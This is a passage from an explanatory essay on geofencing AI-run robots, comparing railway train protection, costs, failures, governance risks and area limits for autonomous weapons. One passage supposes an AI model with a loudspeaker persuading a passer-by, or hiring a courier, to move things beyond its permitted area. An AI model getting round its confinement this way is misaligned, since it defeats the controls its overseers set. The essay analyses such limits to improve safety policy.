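This curve is the buffer formula from earlier, without the position error and solved for speed. A train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared after a four-second delay needs about 1,590 metres to stop from 160 kilometres per hour. With 500 metres left, it may go no faster than 86 kilometres per hour. If the driver exceeds the speed the curve allows, the computer first warns the driver and then applies the brakes.

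The train measures its position by counting wheel turns since the last transponder. The ETCS specification allows an error of five metres plus 5 per cent of the distance travelled, so one kilometre past a transponder, the measured position may be off by up to 55 metres. The next transponder corrects most of this error. The computer brakes as if the train were as far forward as the error allows.

The brakes are fail-safe. On a conventional train, air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train keeps them released, so they apply if the pipe breaks or the computer opens a valve. The computer can also stop the train if the radio link fails for too long.

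The safety target for ETCS equipment is about two dangerous failures per billion hours of operation for each train. At that rate, a railway with 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have one such failure a century on average. The containment rule for higher-risk European drone flights allows one escape per 10,000 flight hours, a rate 50,000 times as high. But the railway target covers only the equipment, and excludes problems such as slippery rails or a driver entering the wrong braking data.

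### What train protection costs and how it fails

After a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people in 2008, the United States required its own version, positive train control, on many lines. The first deadline was the end of 2015, but the railways didn't finish until the end of 2020, with about 57,500 miles of route equipped. The large freight companies alone spent more than $10 billion, or at least $170,000 a mile.

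American accident investigators counted about 300 deaths over roughly 50 years that such a system could have prevented, or about six a year. At that rate, the system would save about 180 lives over 30 years, at a cost of more than $55 million each. That is several times what the US government normally considers worth spending to save a life. The calculation leaves out prevented injuries and damage, which would strengthen the case for the system, and maintenance costs, which would weaken it. Hardware enforcement can therefore be hard to justify on cost even when it works very well.

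Most of the known failures had causes outside the braking calculation. In October 2017, several trains on the Cambrian line in Wales ran at up to 80 kilometres per hour where a temporary limit of 30 applied. A signalling computer had restarted the evening before without loading the temporary limits, but the signallers' screens still showed them as active. The trains stayed within the limits they received, so the fault was in the boundary data, much as if a robot's list of stay-out zones had failed to load.

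In July 2013, a train entered a curve at Santiago de Compostela in Spain at 179 kilometres per hour, more than twice the limit of 80. About 80 people died. ETCS covered most of the line but ended a few kilometres before the curve, and the operator had switched it off on that type of train because it was unreliable. A simpler system was still working, but it did not control speed at the curve.

In June 2009, a Washington Metro collision killed nine people after the track equipment failed to detect a stationary train and the automatic controls let the next one run into it. The Metro used an older system than ETCS, but a geofence that relies on a single source of position is also vulnerable to an undetected error in that source.

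### What trains have that robots lack

A train's position is a single number, the distance along its track. The train can't leave the track to get around a transponder, so a few devices per kilometre are enough. The example zone for the delivery robot needed more than 3,100 short-range tags because the robot could cross the perimeter anywhere. An error of 55 metres is also much less harmful on a track, where it can only be forwards or backwards, than on a sidewalk, where it could put the robot on the other side of a railway line.

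The railway company also controls the track, so it can install the same protection on every train and refuse entry to any train without it. Nobody controls a public sidewalk in this way. A city that installed transponders on every street would still have to persuade each robot maker to build robots that read them.

Stopping is usually safe for a train because the signalling system withholds permission to proceed from the train behind, but a robot that stops on a road has no such protection from traffic. Fail-safe brakes are the easiest of these conditions to copy, at least on the ground. A small wheeled robot can use a spring-loaded brake that engages when power is lost, much as a train's air brakes engage when air pressure is lost, but a flying drone has no equivalent.

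Some robot operators can recreate most of the conditions found on a railway. A mine, port or warehouse has one owner, who can mark fixed routes, install the necessary equipment on every vehicle and keep other traffic out. A robot following a marked route there is in nearly the same position as a train, except that it can steer off the route. Its monitor therefore also has to check for sideways movement and cut the power when the robot leaves the route.

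## Would confining AI-run robots to an area limit the harm they can do?

Even a perfect geofence prevents only the harm that a robot would have to leave the area to cause. A warehouse robot that never leaves its marked route can still run over a worker's foot.

### Harms that depend on place

Vermeer and colleagues worry about hijacked drones that follow people from their homes, and about humanoid robots that attack people at home. A geofence that kept a drone within a garden would stop it from following someone any farther. Geofencing would not protect someone from a humanoid robot in their home, because the home is inside the robot's permitted area.

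| Harm | Stay-in zone | Stay-out zone |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a substation | Prevents it if the substation is outside the zone | Prevents it if someone has mapped the substation |
| Leaving the work site | Prevents it | No effect |
| Following a person home | Ends the pursuit at the edge | Helps only if the home has its own zone |
| Injuring someone in the permitted area | No effect | No effect |
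| Attacking other computers over a network | No effect | No effect |
| Persuading a person or directing another machine | No effect | No effect |

A stay-in zone also excludes places that nobody thought to map, but a robot in a large zone can still reach many people. Avride's robot mapped a two-mile radius in Arlington, an area of about 12.6 square miles. At Arlington's density of roughly 9,000 people per square mile, more than 110,000 people would live in an area that size, and a robot confined to it could follow any of them home.

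Some robots also work in the places that most need protection. A refinery can keep delivery drones out, but its own inspection robot has to be there. Vermeer and colleagues imagine an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in which hijacked locomotives block the railway to the docks. The locomotives could do this without leaving the tracks they normally use.

A robot can also do harm without moving. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree that could let a compromised robot infect and take over others within Bluetooth range. An AI model with a loudspeaker could ask a passer-by to carry a parcel out of the area, and one with internet access could hire a courier.

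Limits on communication would do more to prevent these harms. Vermeer and colleagues suggest allowing mobile robots to receive wireless signals only from authorised controllers, and requiring human approval before an advanced AI builds or downloads a program that controls a robot. They also want robots to have only the hardware their job requires, since a hacked robot vacuum is much less dangerous than a hacked humanoid. Limiting a robot's grip strength or top speed protects people everywhere, including inside the geofence.

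A rough formula for the share of harm that a geofence prevents is

$$H = s \times z \times e$$

where $s$ is the share of harm that requires the robot to go somewhere it shouldn't, $z$ is the chance that the boundary excludes that place, and $e$ is the chance that the boundary holds. With made-up values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the geofence prevents 18 per cent of the harm. Better hardware that raises $e$ to 0.99 brings this to about 20 per cent, while a better map that raises $z$ to 0.9 brings it to 32. The result is different for a hijacked robot. If the hijacker can switch off a software boundary, $e$ is close to zero without separate hardware, and the best map in the world is useless.

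### Five kinds of machine

The feasibility of a geofence varies a great deal between machines.

| Machine | Positioning | Enforcement now | Safe state | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Laser scans, floor tags, ceiling cameras | Walls, software zones, safety-rated stops for people | Braked, with its load lowered | A safety-rated position check at the exits |
| Sidewalk delivery robot | Satellites, cameras, street maps | Company software and remote staff | Braked, clear of roads and railways | An independent position near buildings, live emergency zones |
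| Robot mower | Buried wire, or satellites with corrections | The mower's own software | Wheels and blade stopped | A separate monitor, a check on the owner's map |
| Drone | Satellites, inertial sensors | Mostly warnings, with blocking on some models | Landed | A light, separate cut-off and a safe way down |
| Household humanoid | Cameras and a map of the home | Software no-go zones | Sitting or crouching, hands empty | An independent indoor position, a safety standard for homes |

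Warehouses are the easiest case because the building already has walls, so only the doors need guarding. Much of the equipment already exists. In Nvidia's design for warehouse cameras, software tracks the position, speed and path of each forklift and can report when one crosses a line at a doorway. The program that decides whether to stop the forklift runs on a "safety island", a part of the chip with its own power, clock and connections.

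That design would still need changes to serve as a geofence. The software that locates the forklift in the camera images runs outside the safety island, so the island relies on a position it can't verify. When the cameras become unreliable, the system falls back on the forklift's onboard safety functions, which protect people nearby but don't keep the forklift in the building. A geofence would instead need a permission signal that the forklift must receive to keep moving. A tag reader on the forklift and a few tags in the floor at each door would be a simpler backup.

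Sidewalk robots can stop safely along most of their route, and their company can update them all. But they can misjudge their position beside tall buildings, and, as in Chandler, zones can change faster than the map. A city could require the company to pay for an independent monitor for the few places where a mistake could be deadly, such as railway crossings, and leave the rest to software. Radio tags at those crossings would also avoid position errors caused by reflected satellite signals.

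Robot mowers are probably the best everyday example of a precise satellite boundary. Lawns are often open to the sky, and a small base station in the garden can reduce the positioning error to a few centimetres. The mower is slow and can stop almost anywhere. But the worst harm it normally does is inside the boundary, where its blade can injure hedgehogs. Because hedgehogs come out at night, Cologne banned robot mowers at night in 2024. That rule is much easier to enforce than a boundary because the mower needs only a clock.

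Geofence enforcement on drones has weakened since DJI replaced its blocks with warnings, and the FAA's proposed flight restrictions would not change that. Weight is also an obstacle because NASA's Safeguard geofencing prototype was nearly twice as heavy as a 250-gram drone. Regulators could start with larger delivery drones, which could carry a lighter version and whose operators already need permission to fly.

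Household humanoids are the hardest case. The robot company 1X, which opened orders for its humanoid Neo in October 2025, said that owners could put parts of the home off limits and that its staff would sometimes control Neo remotely for tasks the robot had not yet learned. The off-limits areas help against a careless operator, but they depend on the robot's own cameras and software.

Closed doors won't stop a robot that can open them, so the boundary has to be one the robot can't unlock. A radio beacon of the kind described earlier could keep the robot within, say, 15 metres of the middle of the house. That would stop it from walking down the street but not from entering the nursery. Most of the dangers such a robot poses, such as falling onto a child or spilling a pan of hot oil, can occur in rooms where it is allowed.

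### Who pays, and for which robots

Suppose a separate monitor with its own receiver and relay adds $200 to a robot's price. That is a fifth of the price of a $1,000 mower, but only 1 per cent of the price of a Neo. In both cases the buyer pays, but much of the benefit goes to neighbours and the owners of places the robot might have entered. This helps explain why NASA spent years looking for companies to license Safeguard.

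Fleet operators have more reason to pay, because they can lose their permit after one bad accident. For other robots, Vermeer and colleagues mention making manufacturers and sellers liable for harm. Liability would encourage them to fit a monitor if it cost less than the accidents it prevented. But liability works badly for catastrophes, because a small company can't pay for a burned-down refinery and has little reason to insure against one.

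Adding a geofence monitor to robots already in use is difficult. When the FAA introduced Remote ID, owners of older drones could attach a small broadcast module, which was feasible because the module only transmits. A geofence monitor has to interrupt the motor supply or apply the brakes, and a badly installed one could stop the machine in a dangerous place. If the installation creates a new hazard that needs further safeguards, the EU's Machinery Regulation may give the installer the legal duties of a manufacturer. For most older robots, the realistic retrofit is a software update, but this does not stop an intruder who controls the main computer.

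Resale causes a different problem, because a mower that changes hands needs a new boundary and somebody must have the authority to load it. If any new owner can reset the zone, a thief can too. But if only the previous owner or the manufacturer can reset it, an honest buyer may have a machine that won't move. The manufacturer may also have closed. Embodied, which made a talking robot for children called Moxie, ran out of money in late 2024 and warned parents that the robots would stop working without its servers. Similarly, a robot that needs its manufacturer's signature for every new map couldn't get one after the manufacturer closed.

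Vermeer and colleagues suggest that the United States could require foreign manufacturers, like domestic ones, to meet safety standards before selling robots there. Governments can conveniently enforce such standards by withholding radio approval, because nearly every robot contains a radio that needs official approval. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission used this power to block approval of new foreign-made drone models, though it later made some exceptions. Models it had already approved remained legal, and controls on radios do little about robots that people assemble from separate parts.

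### A mandate or a transmitter

One way to protect a refinery is to require manufacturers to build geofences into their robots. Another is to install a transmitter at the refinery that signals robots to keep away. With a transmitter, the refinery's owner pays for the protection, and the robot needs a working receiver but not a correct position or an up-to-date map.

But the receiver has to be built into the robot, so this option needs a mandate too. A mandate takes years to have its full effect. If robots last five years and sales are steady, only 40 per cent of the robots in use will have a receiver two years after the rule begins. If one new robot in ten is sold without one despite the rule, the share will be 36 per cent.

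If many robots were hijacked at once and 36 per cent of them had working receivers, about a third fewer could reach the refinery. The receivers would not stop a drone built for the attack, so the refinery would still need fences, detection equipment and guards.

A built-in stay-in zone avoids some of these weaknesses. The manufacturer can ship the robot with no permitted area, so it won't move until its owner loads one. The zone then protects every place outside it, including those without a transmitter. Stay-in zones suit mowers, warehouse robots and delivery fleets, which have a regular place of work, but they work poorly for a photographer's drone, whose owner may want to fly it somewhere new every week.

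Governments could reasonably require stay-in zones for robots with a fixed workplace and receivers that detect keep-away signals for robots that roam. The receivers would need to distinguish genuine signals from false ones, because otherwise a prankster with a transmitter could close a street to delivery robots.

### The power to move the boundary

Whoever controls a robot's boundary has some power over its owner and over everyone who depends on it. This power can help the police at a bomb scare, but it can also help officials avoid scrutiny. During the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, the FAA restricted flights over the area at the request of the police. In recordings obtained by the Associated Press, officials acknowledged that the purpose was to keep news helicopters away. If geofencing were compulsory, a similar order could ground every camera drone in the area at once, and the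 pilots could not defy it.

A geofence can work without surveillance, because a monitor that stores its map on board can check the robot's position against it without sending either to anyone. Companies usually collect the data anyway, to find lost robots and investigate accidents. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest a beacon that would broadcast a robot's location and status to people, other robots and authorised controllers nearby. This could be helpful on a sidewalk, but in a home a burglar could use it to learn that a robot was switched on and where it was.

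A map of the rooms a household robot may enter is also a floor plan of the home. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller when he found that he could access thousands of other people's vacuums, including their camera images and floor plans. DJI fixed the flaw. A system that sends boundaries to robots would need much better protection, because an intruder could use it to move or stop the robots as well as to spy on their owners' homes.

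Owners may also lose the use of machines they have paid for. Harishankar Narayanan, an engineer, reported in 2025 that his iLife robot vacuum stopped working after he blocked it from sending data to its manufacturer. He said its logs contained a remote command to disable it. A geofence that owners can't remove would give manufacturers a safety reason to keep the power to disable machines remotely, which they could also use to force owners to buy a subscription.

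Permission systems can also stop many machines by accident. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars reached dark traffic lights at about the same time and sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do. The surge of requests caused delays, and stationary cars added to the congestion. A fleet whose boundary permission expires after two seconds would similarly stop whenever its server failed. Permission that lasts a day would outlast most failures, but a stolen robot could keep moving for up to a day.

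Some of these risks have fairly simple remedies. Separate keys for each city would prevent one stolen key from halting a whole country's robots. An emergency zone could expire after a few hours unless a second official renewed it, and a public record of each zone would help journalists and courts detect abuse. Robots could also leave roads and railway crossings before obeying a mass stop. These measures would not prevent a government from misusing powers its own law grants, so the law needs to specify what a zone may be used for.

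### Area limits for autonomous weapons

Weapons are the only kind of robot for which governments have discussed area limits in international talks. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons wanted states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to an earlier report summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

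The group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was more specific. Under the draft, states should restrict a weapon's "geographical scope" and limit its operation to "a defined perimeter". They should also ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning during the mission, without human intervention. This is close to the requirement that a robot's main software can't edit its boundary, though the draft does not call for separate hardware.

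In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged the group to keep limits on time and space in its text. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that the final text had lost important paragraphs. The December draft is therefore evidence of what states were considering, not of what they accepted.

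A perimeter is harder to define because the report's description of an autonomous weapon covers a combination of weapons and other components "operating together". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the components may change during an operation, as one sensor finds a target and another confirms it. A perimeter could apply to the drone that carries the explosive, to the sensors that guide it or to the places it may strike. Limiting where it may strike matters most for protecting civilians.

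Even a well-defined perimeter protects only the people outside it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, about two years earlier. Their maker said that after launch "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. The area limit worked as intended, but it would not have protected a civilian inside. In July 2026 a Russian drone sent to destroy propane tanks at a gas station failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Any perimeter wide enough for the drone to reach the tanks would probably have included those civilians.

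Jamming is also common at the front, so a drone may be unable to determine whether it is inside its perimeter. A fail-safe rule would make it disarm when it loses its position, but armies will resist a rule that lets the enemy disable their weapons with a jammer. A time limit sets a crude boundary, but jamming can't remove it because the drone needs only a clock to enforce it. A drone that can fly at 30 metres per second and must disarm after ten minutes can't strike more than about 18 kilometres from its launch point in still air.

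The treaty conference ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the convention decides by consensus. The experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it is binding.
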